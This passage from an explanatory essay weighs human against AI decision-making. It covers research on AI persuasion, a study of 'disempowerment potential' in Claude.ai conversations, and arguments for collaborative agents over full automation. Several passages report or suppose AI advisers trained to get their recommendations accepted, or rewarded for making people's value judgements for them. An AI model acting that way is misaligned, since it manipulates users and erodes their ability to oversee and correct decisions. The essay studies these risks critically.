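Warnings may help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive, even though 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy threshold. But people can only disclose an intent they know about. If training had taught an adviser to get its recommendations accepted, the clinic might not know this and might honestly describe the adviser as neutral.

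People can also hand over a judgement without any persuasion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe potential of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential of any type occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

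In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, users nearly always asked for the AI's moral verdict and rarely pushed back. The low rate of pushback is partly due to how the researchers defined these cases, which was by how far users relied on the AI's judgement. More independent evidence comes from a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, where those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained its AI adviser on such ratings could therefore reward it for making decisions on people's behalf.

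Sharma and colleagues detected no case in their main sample of someone adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own. Their method could detect this only if the person said so in the same conversation, so the true number is unknown. Asking for a verdict isn't necessarily harmful, since people sensibly defer to doctors and friends. A worried person asking about a partner is also in a different position from a board that keeps minutes and has a week to discuss a decision, so the study is better evidence that some people want an AI to judge for them than that organisations will let it set their goals.

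### Building systems to work with people

Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, think the choice between human and AI decisions depends partly on what kind of AI developers build. In their view, most of the field aims to automate human work completely, although it could also build AI that makes people more capable. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think too much research goes into it.

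Unger and Narayanan describe current agents as keeping a person in the loop only at the start, to assign a task, and at the end, to check the result. They want agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, respond fast enough for a real conversation, and let a person steer continually. They ask readers to imagine coding agents that produced only machine code, with no source code for a programmer to read or change. Such agents might work well, but they would replace programmers instead of making them more capable. Unger and Narayanan think many other professions risk getting tools like that, because few records exist of how people in those professions do their work step by step.

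Working alongside an agent could help people review its objectives, because they could question a subgoal when it comes up. At the clinic, someone would see the agent consider sending frequent callers to an online form, and could ask what happens to patients without a computer. Under the usual arrangement, she would see only a shorter average wait at the end of the month.

However, a quick, talkative collaborator might show people more of its choices while giving them less time to think about each one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its persuasive advantage when they made it both slower and briefer. Because the experiment changed both at once, it doesn't show whether a fast system that gave short answers would avoid the problem.

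Continual steering also takes a person's time, which limits how many agents she can work with. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push out firms that insist on close human involvement. Unger and Narayanan point to a small but growing number of businesses that have turned to collaboration after automation disappointed them. Either could be right, and the answer may differ between industries.

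### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

More evidence could settle some of these disputes, but not all of them.

| Dispute | Evidence that would help | What people could still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI critics find bad targets that people miss? | Trials with planted flaws | Whether something the critic flags is a flaw |
| Does AI advice decide for people? | Experiments with advisers instructed to inform, not persuade | How much influence is acceptable |
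| Do institutions stop listening once they can run without people? | Comparisons of institutions before and after they automate | Whether people should hold power even if an institution treats them well |
| Can collaborative systems compete? | Direct comparisons of results and costs | How much efficiency to give up for a say in the work |

Two people can find out which kind of disagreement they are having by supposing that the facts favour AI. Heidari and Mohseni do this with their own argument. They say that if somebody could verify that an AI shared human aims, there would be less need for people as an independent check on it. Their other reasons, that understanding is valuable in itself and that a society should decide together what to pursue, would be just as strong. Someone who agrees with them would keep the decision with people even if the results were somewhat worse, while someone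 who cares only about results would give it to the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues rely more, but not entirely, on predictions. They would consider it an enormous loss if people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends, even if everyone remained as comfortable as today. So evidence about living standards alone wouldn't change their minds.

People who agree that humans should decide may still disagree about which humans. A patient who has to ring the clinic twice had no say in the manager's target and would have none in an AI's. She could reasonably care more about whether anyone has to answer her when she objects than about whether the manager or the AI chose the target.
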